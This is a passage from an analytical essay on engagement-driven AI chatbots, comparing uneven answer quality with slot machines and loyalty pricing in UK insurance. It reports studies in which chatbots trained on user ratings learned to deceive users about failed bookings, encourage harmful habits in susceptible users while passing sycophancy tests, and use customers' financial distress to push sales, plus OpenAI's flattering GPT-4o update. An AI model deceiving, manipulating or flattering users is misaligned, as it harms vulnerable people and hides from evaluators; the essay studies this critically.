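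Thomas's main comparison is with slot machines that let people bet on many lines at once. A player who bets 20 cents and gets 15 back has lost 5 cents, but the machine still plays its winning sounds. Researchers call this a loss disguised as a win. Thomas argues that a long stretch of AI-written code can feel like an achievement in the same way, until someone finds the bugs weeks later. Gambling researchers call the absorbed state that such machines encourage "dark flow".

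A disguised loss makes failures feel like successes, so the user thinks the tool works more often than it does. This differs from the argument about intermittent reward, which is supposed to keep people trying even though they know that most of their attempts fail.

Thomas also cites a study by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, in which developers thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had actually made them 19% slower. The study used tools from early 2025, so the slowdown is out of date, though the finding that people misjudge their own productivity may well still hold. But the study doesn't show that anyone used the tools compulsively.

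LeadDev's *The "just one more prompt" era is here* (2026) adds interviews with nearly a dozen developers who describe a "slot machine" effect. One of them, an AI security architect named Chuck, often codes into the early morning and sometimes naps in his car during the workday. That sounds unhealthy, but LeadDev also describes Chuck finally getting to build 27 years' worth of ideas. People can lose sleep over a tool because it works well, and we can't tell from interviews how much of the appeal comes from its unpredictability.

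Some programmers reject the comparison because a good coding tool usually succeeds, and clear instructions improve the odds. Both points are fair, although users can undo the first by giving the tool harder tasks until it starts to fail again. Skinner didn't think unpredictable rewards were bad in themselves. Knapp explains that he believed the same kind of reward schedule kept scientists, writers and fishermen going, himself included. He objected to gambling because it "commits a person to repetitious, stultifying behavior" and leaves the gambler with nothing useful. By that standard, a programmer who gets a working program after ten retries is closer to the scientist than to the gambler, while the reverse is true of one who keeps generating tools that nobody uses.

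### An experiment that would settle it

To find out whether uneven quality itself keeps people using a service, researchers would have to hold average quality constant. Suppose they control a chatbot, grade its answers out of 100 and randomly assign users to two groups. The steady group always gets answers scoring 60. The uneven group gets answers scoring 95 on three requests in ten, in random order, and 45 on the other seven. Both groups average 60, wait equally long and can switch to a rival chatbot at any time.

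Equal marks might not be equally useful. If a task needs an answer worth at least 80, the steady group would never finish anything, and the uneven group would have a good reason to keep trying. If 50 were enough, the steady group would always succeed. The researchers could avoid this problem by paying participants in proportion to the marks, but that would make them behave less like ordinary users.

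The researchers would then count requests, days active and tasks completed. They could also lower the quality for both groups near the end and see who kept using the service. Counting requests alone would be misleading, as these possible results for the uneven group show.

| Requests, compared with the steady group | Work completed | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| More | The same or less | Uneven quality keeps people trying without helping them |
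| More | More | People continue because it is worth their while |
| Fewer | The same or less | The bad answers drive people away |

The researchers would also need to compare different kinds of user. They would need about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 55% in the share of users who return. That is a large sample for a university laboratory but a very small one for a company with hundreds of millions of users.

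Nobody appears to have published such an experiment with a chatbot. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) discusses variable-ratio schedules, but it studies how people react to a rare AI failure and states that it does not measure whether they keep trying for a reward. The closest test is still Hochman and Erev's button experiment, in which uneven rewards increased overall use only when the alternative was poor.

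## Chatbots trained on what keeps people talking

A provider can record which chatbot answers people stayed for and train software to produce more like them, without knowing why people come back. If the software also has information about each user, it may learn to treat people differently even if no one at the company writes a rule telling it to. Companies have done this kind of training with real users, but so far researchers have shown it singling out particular people only in simulations.

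### Sending the reply most likely to please

Chai is an app where people talk to characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. It had millions of daily users in 2023. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) describes how the app's developer, Chai Research, made its chatbot more engaging. The chatbot used GPT-J, a small language model even then. The researchers trained it further on novels, because training on ordinary dialogue made it bland.

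The researchers then added a second model, called a reward model, to predict whether a user would react well to a reply. The labels came from users' behaviour, so Chai did not have to pay anyone to judge replies. One version counted a reply as good if the user kept writing afterwards, and another counted it as bad if the user asked for a new one. A third used star ratings, which the app requested for 5% of replies.

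Whenever a user wrote something, the chatbot drafted four replies, and the app sent the one with the highest score:

score of a reply = P(the user reacts well, given the reply and the recent conversation)

The reward model's input included the end of the conversation but not the user's identity. Two people could therefore ask the same question and get different replies because of what they had said earlier.

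Chai tested this on new users for 30 days. The table compares three reward models with the same chatbot without one.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Share of replies regenerated | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user keeps writing | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a new reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

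These are relative changes. If 10 in 100 users would normally be active on day 30, the best reward model would raise that to 13.

The second row has the most surprising result. Avoiding replies that people wanted to regenerate hardly lengthened conversations, yet it improved retention about twice as much as training for longer conversations did. A company could therefore keep a promise not to maximise time spent and still train its chatbot to retain people.

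The paper's abstract reports a larger increase in conversation length, up to 70%. The highest figure in the text of its results is 54%, and about 17 points of that came from switching to a different version of GPT-J. The paper also has "X%" in a few places where a number should be, which is a reason for some caution about its smaller findings.

Drafting four replies takes about four times as much computing as drafting one. Eight drafts made conversations another 7% longer but doubled the computing, and each extra second of waiting made conversations about 3% shorter, so the researchers stayed with four. A reasoning model uses extra computing to get the answer right, whereas Chai used it to find the reply people would enjoy most. That is reasonable for a fictional character, whose conversation has no correct answer, but on a tax question the same method could choose a wrong answer because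 it is friendlier than the right one.

The star ratings also offer evidence on whether occasional excellent replies keep people using a service. A reward model trained to pick replies worth at least three stars made conversations 9.8% longer, while one trained to pick four-star replies made them only 1.2% longer. Irvine and colleagues conclude that avoiding bad replies matters more than finding excellent ones. However, 84% of all ratings were four stars, so users probably gave the top rating to acceptable replies more often than to excellent ones.

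### A different model every turn

Chai later tried mixing several models within one conversation. *Blending Is All You Need* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that picks one of three small models at random each time the user writes. The chosen model generates the next reply from the conversation so far, including the other two models' replies.

The researchers randomly assigned users to the blend, to one of the three models alone, or to OpenAI's much larger GPT-3.5. After 20 days, the blend had higher retention and engagement than any of the others, and it used about a twentieth of the computing that GPT-3.5 needed. The paper gives retention only relative to another model, so it is unclear how many people stayed.

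This is the closest any of these companies came to testing uneven service on real people. The blend was unpredictable by design, and it retained more users than any of its three models did alone. Intermittent reward could explain that, but so could variety, since a character whose replies come from three models may be less repetitive. Lu and colleagues favour a third explanation, that each model picks up strengths from the others' replies. Using the models in a fixed order would have kept the variety and removed most of the randomness, but they did not report such a test.

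The blend chose models at random, regardless of who the user was. As future work, Lu and colleagues proposed replacing the random choice with a router that reads the conversation and picks the model likely to give the most engaging reply. The router would learn from signals such as requests for a new reply.

### Manipulating two users in a hundred

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) investigated what a chatbot might learn from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The best-rated sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. Training made the chatbot more likely to write replies like those in the first group and less likely to write replies like those in the second. The researchers then collected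 new conversations and repeated the process.

They tried this in four situations.

| Situation | What earned good ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user in a therapy-style chat wants to give in to a harmful habit | Support for the habit | To encourage it |
| A booking fails, but the user cannot see the error | Not mentioning the error | To claim that the booking worked, or to talk the user out of it |
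| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | The user tries it and, in the simulation, enjoys it | To leave out the risks |
| A user asks a politically loaded question | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

The main chatbot was Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model that had already been through safety training. It learned the harmful behaviour within a few rounds.

At first every simulated user rewarded such behaviour, which is especially unrealistic for therapy. In the next version, only some therapy users, the susceptible ones, did. The chatbot received a short background on each user, which described susceptible users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful habits in them while giving everyone else sensible advice.

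The chatbot could learn to target susceptible users without the word "gullible" in their backgrounds. In a follow-up where half the users were susceptible, the backgrounds differed only in favourite colour, which was red for susceptible users and blue for the rest. The chatbot learned to target the susceptible users even faster than before. In another version, the backgrounds and opening messages were identical, so the chatbot had to work out which users were susceptible during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others.

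The mistakes are a natural result of training for the best average rating. Suppose a manipulative reply gains 3 points from a susceptible user and loses 1 point with anyone else. If q is the probability that a user is susceptible, manipulation pays when

q > loss / (gain + loss) = 1 / (3 + 1) = 25%

If 2% of users are susceptible to manipulation and the chatbot can't tell which ones, it gets the best average rating by behaving well with everyone. But suppose 90% of susceptible users and 5% of the others mention having nobody to talk to. Out of 10,000 users, 670 will mention it, and 180 of them, or 27%, will be susceptible. Manipulating all 670 would then improve the average rating, even though it fails on 490 of them.

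### Tests and filters that missed it

Standard tests would have had trouble detecting the targeting. Williams and colleagues ran two tests for sycophancy, which is telling people what they want to hear, and one for toxic language. The scores often barely changed even when every user had rewarded bad behaviour in training. When only 2% of users had, the scores were no different from the original model's. The test questions lacked the details about users that triggered the harmful replies.

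Adding examples of safe behaviour to the training had little effect on the harmful replies, even when the examples made up as much as 75% of the data. But it improved the test scores, so a company relying on them would have thought the problem was shrinking.

The researchers also had another language model, GPT-4o mini, remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped. In the booking task, however, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings but started discouraging people from booking at all, which was harder to spot. For example, it questioned whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather.

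When the researchers had a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before it answered, it almost always presented its harmful advice as good for the user.

The users in these experiments were simulated, and their instructions determined how gullible they were. The booking tool always failed, and harmful activities proved enjoyable unrealistically often. Williams and colleagues accept that the set-up is artificial, but argue that a small minority of real people giving similar feedback would be enough to produce the same behaviour. They also found similar behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters. Repeating the training on real people would raise ethical problems. The experiments show that targeting can arise from ordinary training, but not how often it does.

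Williams and colleagues also point out that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do very harmful things occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback, including Chai. It is plausible but unproven that this training contributed, partly because companion apps may attract more lonely people.

### Newer models and real users

Nobody appears to have repeated the training experiment directly. In the nearest recent work, *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 language models a sales target through hidden instructions, without further training. In one case, an airline customer who is short of money asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without a target, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. When instructed to promote the voucher, it used the customer's lack of money as a reason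 to take it.

Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the option the company wanted, and 12 used customers' distress or money problems to do so. The basic instruction named only the option to promote, not the customer's troubles. Among the nine models whose weights anyone can download, replies used a customer's finances as leverage more often when money was tight than when it was not, and the sales target widened that gap by 10.4 percentage points. It widened the equivalent gap between anxious and calm customers by 6.7 points. But the models took less advantage of customers who admitted knowing little about the subject than of those who knew more.

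OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol was the exception, pushing the company's option in at most 2.1% of replies. At least one recent model can evidently resist such instructions, but this result doesn't show whether it would still do so after months of training on users' ratings.

Meta has done that kind of training with real users, though its aim was to win approval, not to target users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether Meta AI users would react to a reply with a heart. They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active one to two weeks later. They then trained three versions of a chatbot, varying the weight on hearts while keeping the weights on helpfulness and safety fixed.

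In a live A/B test, the version trained with the most weight on hearts got 28% more hearts than the version with no weight on them, a rise from about 1.0 to 1.3 hearts per thousand replies. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell. The chatbot became "more positive and bubbly", and too much of this training led it to sign off with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", presumably because users often give a heart at the end of a conversation.

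Han and colleagues did not report whether the chatbot treated vulnerable users differently. Their results confirm that real users' reactions can change a chatbot's behaviour in ways its makers did not want, and that these changes can be silly and harmless.

### When the choice is a model

These experiments mostly changed what a chatbot wrote, but the same kind of training could teach a router which model to give each person. Suppose a router earns 1 point when a subscriber renews for another month and loses 0.02 points for the cost of using the reasoning model that month. The renewal rates below are invented.

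| | Renews with the fast model | Renews with the reasoning model | Score with fast | Score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contented subscriber | 98% | 98% | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Frustrated subscriber | 60% | 70% | 0.60 | 0.68 |

A router that learned to maximise its score would give the fast model to contented subscribers and the reasoning model to frustrated ones. Its engineers would have given it only two sensible-sounding goals, to retain subscribers and avoid waste. If the score didn't penalise the use of computing power, the router would have no reason to deny contented subscribers the better model.

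Hiding account histories from the router would make this harder but might not prevent it, because frustration often shows in the conversation itself. Training the router on whether answers were correct would be a better safeguard.

The router would also be harder to train than the simulated chatbot was, because ratings arrive within seconds, whereas a renewal may come weeks later and depend on hundreds of answers. Han and colleagues warn that retention is much harder to predict from a chatbot's replies than hearts are.

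### Choosing which updates to release

A company can also optimise for retention without using it in training. If it tests several updates on small groups of users and releases only those that bring people back more often, the released updates will tend to increase retention. The process resembles natural selection, and it works even if the engineers wrote each update for another purpose.

People return to flattering chatbots as well as useful ones, so choosing the version with the highest return rate also favors flattery. Suppose a company tests five versions that vary independently in usefulness and flattery. Differences in usefulness typically move the share of users who return each day by 0.3 percentage points up or down, and differences in flattery move it by 0.4, for a combined effect of 0.5 points (√(0.3² + 0.4²)). If the effects follow a bell curve, the version with the highest return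 rate should beat the average one by about 0.58 points. Flattery accounts for 64% of the variation (0.4² / 0.5²), so it should supply 64% of the gain, or 0.37 points.

Testing for ability beforehand can make this worse. If only the most capable versions reach the A/B test, they will be fairly similar in usefulness, so more of the difference between them will be in their manner.

This pressure has probably been weak so far, because a release test yields little more than a yes or no for each update, while training can draw on millions of individual ratings. The pressure would grow if companies tested many more versions, or if they also used the same reactions in training. Han and colleagues suggest something close to this, using predicted hearts to help decide which models to release. Across ten earlier versions of Meta's chatbot, the predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in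 hearts that real users gave.

### ChatGPT's sycophantic update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users quickly complained about its absurd flattery. The model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem mainly to training. The update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new reward signal, and OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI's pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like it, and OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response.

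In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report what the A/B tests measured. From many versions, OpenAI chose the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety and tested them on users. According to four employees, users preferred the replies of a version called HH and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user, but OpenAI released it anyway. OpenAI's own account lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and "usage patterns" among its measures in such tests, but does not mention daily return.

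The episode fits the argument about selection fairly well, since OpenAI picked the version that brought people back, and that version was unusually flattering. But the flattery came from training on ratings, and the flattering version then did better in the A/B test. Training may also have relied on users' reactions more than OpenAI's account suggests. According to excerpts from The Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google* on a personal website, ChatGPT asked users to choose between two answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on their choices. Training on those choices puts far more pressure on a model's behaviour than approving or rejecting each release.

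Complaints only partly fixed the problem. They forced OpenAI to withdraw the version whose flattery was obvious, but the company went back to a version from late March, known as GG, which Altman's own comments at the time implied was also too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG because it did not want to lose gains in maths, science and coding, and hundreds of millions of people went on using this milder version.

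In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This would help if OpenAI measured whether people were glad of the advice months later. Measuring whether they came back would be much less useful, because HH had done well at bringing people back daily.

Averages can also hide serious harm to a few people. The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. In an A/B test with 100,000 users, that would be about 70 people. If all 70 became dangerously attached to the chatbot and returned daily, the average return rate would rise by at most 0.07 percentage points, and the tested change would look like an improvement.

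There is no evidence that GPT-4o had learned to single these people out, as the simulated chatbot did. It flattered users in general, and some were much more vulnerable to flattery than others. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse, but it had no evidence of a broad effect.

After the episode, OpenAI promised to block updates that showed bad behaviour even if they did well in A/B tests. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less flattering and, according to outside experts, safer. But in October the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users, and a linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. In December OpenAI removed the GPT-5 router for free users after it reportedly lowered the number of daily active users.

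## British insurance: charging loyal customers more, and whether that is wrong

Until 2022, many British home and motor insurers predicted which customers were unlikely to leave and charged them more. They did this deliberately, whereas software that learns from users' reactions can single people out without anyone intending it. The insurers varied the price rather than the quality of the service, but the case is otherwise close to the tax-form example, and it is unusually well documented. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, investigated the practice, banned it and later measured the ban's effects.

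### How loyal customers came to pay more

An insurer works out what a customer's claims will probably cost, then adds its running costs and a margin. According to the FCA's *General insurance pricing practices* (2019), all but one of the firms it studied varied the margin between customers. Most used "retention models", which estimate how a price change would affect a customer's chance of renewing. Some firms' pricing models used more than 400 pieces of information. The information insurers used included where people shopped, which web browser they used and what time of day they bought the policy.

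New customers usually got a low price, sometimes below what the policy cost to provide. In a practice the industry calls price walking, the insurer then raised the price at each renewal until it had recovered the discount, and in many cases continued raising it after that.

To compare people with different risks, the FCA calculated a margin for each policy:

customer margin = (premium − expected cost of claims) / premium

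After allowing for age and other differences, customers who had stayed for more than ten years paid a margin about 32 percentage points higher than new customers for home insurance, and 25 points higher for motor insurance. For example, if a new home insurance customer's claims will cost £100 a year on average and the insurer charges £125, the margin is 20%. An equally risky customer who has stayed for more than ten years would pay about £208, a margin of 52%.

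Annual increases explain only part of that gap. Margins rose mainly over the first five renewals and changed little afterwards. People paying high margins were also slightly more likely to renew, so they made up a growing share of the remaining customers.

The FCA called a price high if it was at least 50% above the market average for the customer's risk. In 2018 about 6 million policyholders paid high prices. Paying the average price would have saved them £1.2 billion, or roughly £200 each. Nearly half of the motor customers paying high prices had been with their insurer for less than four years.

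Some customers got the extra charge reduced or removed by objecting to it. The Fraser of Allander Institute's *The price of loyalty* describes a home insurance policy that renewed automatically at 44% above the price for a new customer. After a short phone call, the insurer refunded the difference. In the FCA's survey, 60% of the people who tried to negotiate got a lower price for the same cover.

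### What the ban did

Since January 2022, insurers have not been allowed to quote a renewing customer more than they would quote an equivalent new customer who came through the same channel, such as a particular price comparison site. The FCA's *ICOBS 6B Home insurance and motor insurance pricing* lets an insurer raise the price if the customer's risk has gone up, or charge loyal customers less than new ones. The FCA's *General insurance pricing practices* (2021) explains that senior managers must confirm every year that their firm has complied.

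The FCA expected customers to save £4.2 billion over ten years. In its *General insurance pricing practices market study* (2021), it accepted that prices could rise for people who regularly shopped around, including younger customers, but argued that many of their existing deals were "unsustainably low" because loyal customers were subsidising them.

Chan, Maxwell and colleagues (2025), in *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies*, compared average prices before and after the ban.

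| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Home: extra paid by existing customers | £95.38 | £49.17 |
| Motor: average price for new customers | £458.24 | £569.38 |
| Motor: average price for existing customers | £437.48 | £460.19 |

The price gap between new and existing customers almost halved in home insurance. It grew in motor insurance, which the FCA also counts as a success. Existing motor customers make fewer claims, so they should pay much less than new ones, but before the ban they paid only slightly less.

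These averages also reflect several years of high inflation. To isolate the effect of the ban, Chan and colleagues compared groups of policies that insurers had been price walking with groups they had not. They estimate that the ban lowered the average motor premium by £6.63, with a plausible range from £0.68 to £12.59. This is only around 1.5% of a typical premium, but the total saving is about £1.6 billion over ten years. They found no significant effect on average home insurance prices, although loyal customers had been paying the highest margins on home insurance. The ban seems to have moved costs from existing customers to new ones much more than it reduced costs overall.

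Nobody knows which kinds of people gained, because the data covered policies rather than policyholders. Chan and colleagues point out that the winners could be vulnerable people who had struggled to shop around, or wealthy people who had never bothered to.

### How insurers adapted

After the ban, motor insurance customers who did not switch still paid 40% more than the cheapest price available to them, according to *Regulating Inaction* (Coen, Gavazza and colleagues, 2026). The paper studied 8 million quote requests made on Compare the Market, a price comparison site, between 2019 and 2023. The 40% gap is measured against the best offer from any insurer, so it doesn't mean that the customers' own insurers broke the rules.

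One reason is that insurers launched more products. A made-up example shows why that helps them. An insurer has 90,000 existing customers who will pay £500 for a policy that costs £400 to provide. It could also attract 10,000 new customers, but only if it charges them £410 or less.

| | Existing customers pay | New customers pay | Insurer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the ban | £500 | £410 | £9.1 million |
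| After the ban, one low price | £410 | £410 | £1 million |
| After the ban, one high price | £500 | They go elsewhere | £9 million |
| After the ban, with a second product | £500 | £410 | £9.1 million |

If the insurer has only one product, it does best to keep the high price and give up on new customers. But it can launch a second policy with slightly different cover at £410 and keep selling the old one at £500. Coen and colleagues found that the third of firms with the most existing customers increased their number of products by 50% after the ban, while other firms hardly changed theirs.

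Insurers also offered smaller first-year discounts to people who probably wouldn't shop around later. These included younger people, people with cheaper cars and people who were out of work because of illness or disability. Once insurers could no longer freely raise these customers' prices at renewal, they had less reason to attract them with a discount. Some of the people the ban was supposed to protect may therefore pay more in their first year, though they should face smaller increases afterwards.

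The ban covers discrimination by how long someone has been a customer, which is narrower than discrimination by how likely they are to stay. Chan and colleagues confirm that an insurer may still charge some types of customer a higher margin than others, even if those types also tend to stay longer.

The FCA's *Regulatory Priorities* (2026) lists the reduction in price walking among the regulator's achievements. The FCA has also consulted on dropping three of the data returns that insurers file about their pricing. Results published two months later by Coen and colleagues suggest that the regulator should be careful about collecting less data.

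A similar rule could require AI providers to give long-standing subscribers at least the quality that new subscribers on the same plan would get for the same request. This would protect the two-year subscriber in the tax-form example, but not a new subscriber whom the provider had already identified as someone who would put up with worse answers.

### Does somebody else benefit?

*Differential pricing*, by Byrne and McCarthy, defines the practice as charging people different prices for similar goods. Many examples, such as student discounts, are popular. In *The Ethics of Price Discrimination* (2011), the philosopher Juan Elegido argues that some products could not exist if everyone had to pay the same price, and that a good deal does not become unjust just because someone else got a better one.

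The FCA found no sign that charging some insurance customers more allowed companies to serve others who could not otherwise afford cover, which is the usual defence of the practice. If the low prices had been reaching people who struggled to pay, insurers should have earned lower margins on poorer customers. But on policies covering both buildings and contents, they earned higher margins on households with incomes below £30,000. The test was limited because the data included only people who already had insurance.

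AI providers already keep free plans affordable by giving free users a cheaper model. They can do this openly, and without predicting who will tolerate worse answers. This weakens one defense a provider might offer, that it saves money on loyal subscribers to pay for its free plan.

A related defence is that the money goes to new customers. Frontier Economics' *Loyalty penalties and the limits of competitive markets* argues that competition forces firms to spend what they earn from loyal customers on introductory offers. Suppose a policy costs £100 a year to provide, half of all policies are new, and insurers charge £80 in the first year and £120 afterwards. If a ban makes them charge everyone £100, customers as a group save nothing. On this view, customers could never have saved most of the £1.2 billion, and the small effect Chan and colleagues found is roughly what we would expect.

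This is a good reply to the charge that insurers were simply pocketing the money, but a weaker one to the customers who paid more. In the example, someone who switches every year pays £800 over ten years, while someone who stays pays £1,160. Attracting new customers is also expensive. The FCA put the cost at £2.3 billion a year, which all customers ultimately pay.

Frustrated users and users who might leave are not always the same people, which weakens the most appealing defence in the AI case, that helping a frustrated user is just good service. A waiter who has brought the wrong dish twice should give that table more attention, and nobody at the other tables would complain. But a user who has had three bad answers in a row may keep all their work in the chatbot and have no intention of cancelling. A provider that cares about frustration would give that user the stronger model, while one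 that cares only about churn would not. Insurers behaved like the second provider when they cut prices only for people who phoned to complain.

### Taking advantage of people who stay

In *Exploitation* (1996), the philosopher Alan Wertheimer describes exploitation as taking unfair advantage of someone. A deal can be exploitative even if both sides agree to it and gain from it. A driver stuck in the snow is better off paying a tow truck owner ten times the normal price than staying there, but the owner has still taken unfair advantage. One way to judge such a deal is to compare its price with what the price would have been in a competitive market.

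Price walking looks exploitative by that standard. Loyal customers wanted insurance and were better off with it, but Chan and colleagues describe the prices these customers paid as rising "above the competitive market level". Insurers could charge that much because they had worked out which customers would not shop around.

An insurer that uses a retention model to charge loyal customers more can't defend itself by pointing to those who could have left easily. Switching insurer takes less than an hour, and a well-paid lawyer who prefers to spend that hour on something else doesn't seem to be a victim. But the model predicts who will stay without identifying why, so the insurer treats the lawyer the same way as someone who is too ill to deal with the paperwork.

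Insurers can also reply that they were not making excessive profits, and the FCA agreed that there was no evidence that they were. Home insurers made about £25 per policy on an average premium of £231. But an insurer can exploit one customer for the benefit of another, and that is roughly what happened if the extra money from loyal customers went on discounts for people who shopped around.

The argument could be stronger for chatbots. Insurance customers can switch to a similar policy from a rival when theirs ends after a year, whereas chatbot users may be reluctant to leave behind saved conversations that the provider encouraged them to keep. But the competitive test could favour the provider. If loyal subscribers get a weaker model that is still better than anything else available for $20 a month, they are getting at least what a competitive market would give them. They might still have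 reason to complain, but the provider would not be exploiting them.

### Do companies owe anything to loyal customers?

Many people think it is wrong to penalise loyalty, whether or not the customer could have left. In the FCA's survey, 87% of home insurance customers thought it unfair for a customer of five years to pay more than a comparable new customer. About 80% also thought it fair that people who shop around save money. These answers are hard to reconcile, because if people who switch pay less, people who stay pay more than they do.

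The survey also asked about someone who couldn't shop around because of a major change in their life, such as a new baby. Only 53% of home insurance customers thought it unfair for that person to pay more, a smaller share than for the five-year customer. This may seem surprising, because the new parent had a good excuse. Perhaps people object to the penalty on loyalty itself, or perhaps the two questions were worded differently.

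Customers can object to being penalised for loyalty without expecting a reward for it. The FCA's rule follows this distinction. It bars insurers from charging loyal customers extra but doesn't require them to offer a discount. A sceptic may be right that "loyalty" is a flattering name for not getting round to switching, and that companies have no duty to reward it, but the rule is consistent with that view.

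Applied to AI, the same principle would allow a provider to treat all subscribers alike or to give long-standing subscribers better answers than new ones. New subscribers might dislike getting worse answers, but they would have a reason to stay. The principle would rule out moving people to a weaker model because they had shown they would probably keep paying.

### Paying the same and getting less

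Insurance customers could see what they were paying, and about 90% of people in the survey believed that new customers paid less. But many didn't know why their own price had gone up, and about a third assumed that insurance had become more expensive to provide. The FCA's *General insurance pricing practices market study* adds that many people on very high prices wrongly believed their insurer was offering them a competitive deal.

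A subscriber whose chatbot has quietly got worse knows even less. They pay the same $20 as everyone else for a plan with the same name, so they assume they are buying the same thing. The provider knows they are not, and saves money because of their mistake.

The provider could reply that it never promised identical answers, and that its terms of service warn that performance may vary. That is a fair reply to someone who got a slow answer on a busy afternoon, but a poor one if the provider chose who would get the slow answers. A general warning about variation doesn't excuse deliberately giving some customers worse service than others.

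The deception would also be much harder to discover. Someone who suspects that their insurance is too expensive can compare it with another quote in a few minutes. Suppose a chatbot answers correctly 85% of the time for new subscribers and 80% of the time for loyal ones. To have a good chance of detecting the difference, someone would need to mark about 900 answers from each type of account. Most users would also struggle to mark them, because people tend to ask chatbots about things they don't know.

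Insurance has this problem too, because customers find out how good a policy is only when they make a claim. The FCA recognised that insurers might respond to the ban by making policies worse instead of more expensive, so under its rules long-standing customers should not get poorer service or cover than newer customers with the same product. But the regulator has found it difficult to tell whether quality has changed. Chan and colleagues found in insurers' own data that payouts were stable and some cover limits had risen, while motor customers had to pay more towards each claim. They could not say whether policies had become better or worse overall.

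The consumer group Fairer Finance thinks policies did get worse. It points to research showing that the number of cheap "essentials" policies, which offer less cover, had tripled, and finds it strange that the FCA does not accept that the ban contributed. An ordinary subscriber has little hope of settling the same question for a chatbot if a regulator with detailed records can't settle it for insurance.

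### Who ends up with the worse deal

A company that targets customers who don't switch may end up targeting people who can't easily switch. In the UK insurance market, over-65s make up 32% of those who pay a loyalty penalty but 23% of the population, according to UNSW BusinessThink's *How banning loyalty penalties can help*. It reports similar patterns for people with low incomes or health problems. In the FCA's survey, 12% of home insurance customers had let their policy renew without doing any research, compared with 25% of those who were not confident about managing money.

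Older people paid more mainly because they had been customers for longer. Among customers who had been with their insurer for the same length of time, insurers did not consistently earn higher margins on older people than on younger ones. One in three people who paid high prices had at least one sign of vulnerability, such as poor health or little money to fall back on, but the FCA found that none of these signs was consistently more common among people who paid high prices than among other customers.

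Several insurers had already tried to limit the harm. Some stopped using renewal predictions to set prices for customers above a certain age, and others capped their margins. These measures are more useful for the customers a company has thought of than for those whose difficulties don't appear in its data, and insurers usually heard from their customers only once a year.

Nobody has published data on which chatbot users would be most tolerant of worse answers. They could be people who don't know better models exist or can't tell when an answer is wrong. They could also be experienced programmers who have built their work around one product and are quick to notice mistakes. The argument from vulnerability would be strong for the first group and weak for the second, so a provider can't dismiss it without checking who these users are.

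### Uneven quality as manipulation

Insurers that use price walking take advantage of people who do nothing. A provider that deliberately gave some users mostly poor answers and an occasional excellent one would instead be using intermittent rewards, which are supposed to make people do more.

Philosophers disagree about what makes an influence manipulative. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, in *Online Manipulation* (2019), emphasise that manipulation is hidden and exploits weaknesses in how a person makes decisions. Robert Noggle, in *Manipulative Actions* (1996), describes it as deliberately leading someone's beliefs, desires or emotions astray, which is possible even if the person can see it happening.

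Timed successes could lead some users to keep trying because they thought the task was hard and another attempt might work. Their reasoning would be sensible, but based on false evidence from the provider, which could have given them the good answer at the start. Other users might keep trying even after deciding it wasn't worth it, as some gamblers do. The provider would then be bypassing their judgement.

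Readers choose a thriller partly for the suspense, whereas someone asking about a tax form wants the answer. This difference weakens the defence that novelists and game designers also make people wait for what they want. The provider might also point out that there is little evidence the method would work on chatbot users. That makes the practice less dangerous, but an attempt to manipulate someone can be wrong even if it fails.

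Uneven answers are not manipulative if they are uneven only because the model is unreliable. It is harder to judge a provider that discovers an unreliable model keeps certain users coming back and then withholds the improved version from them. Although the provider did not design the unevenness, it is now using it to retain those users.

Hidden influence can also look like kindness. The players who were secretly given easier puzzles probably thought they had improved, and they spent more money. This is mild manipulation that many players would probably forgive, though it would be harder to forgive a company for secretly making the levels more difficult.

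### Would it be enough to tell people?

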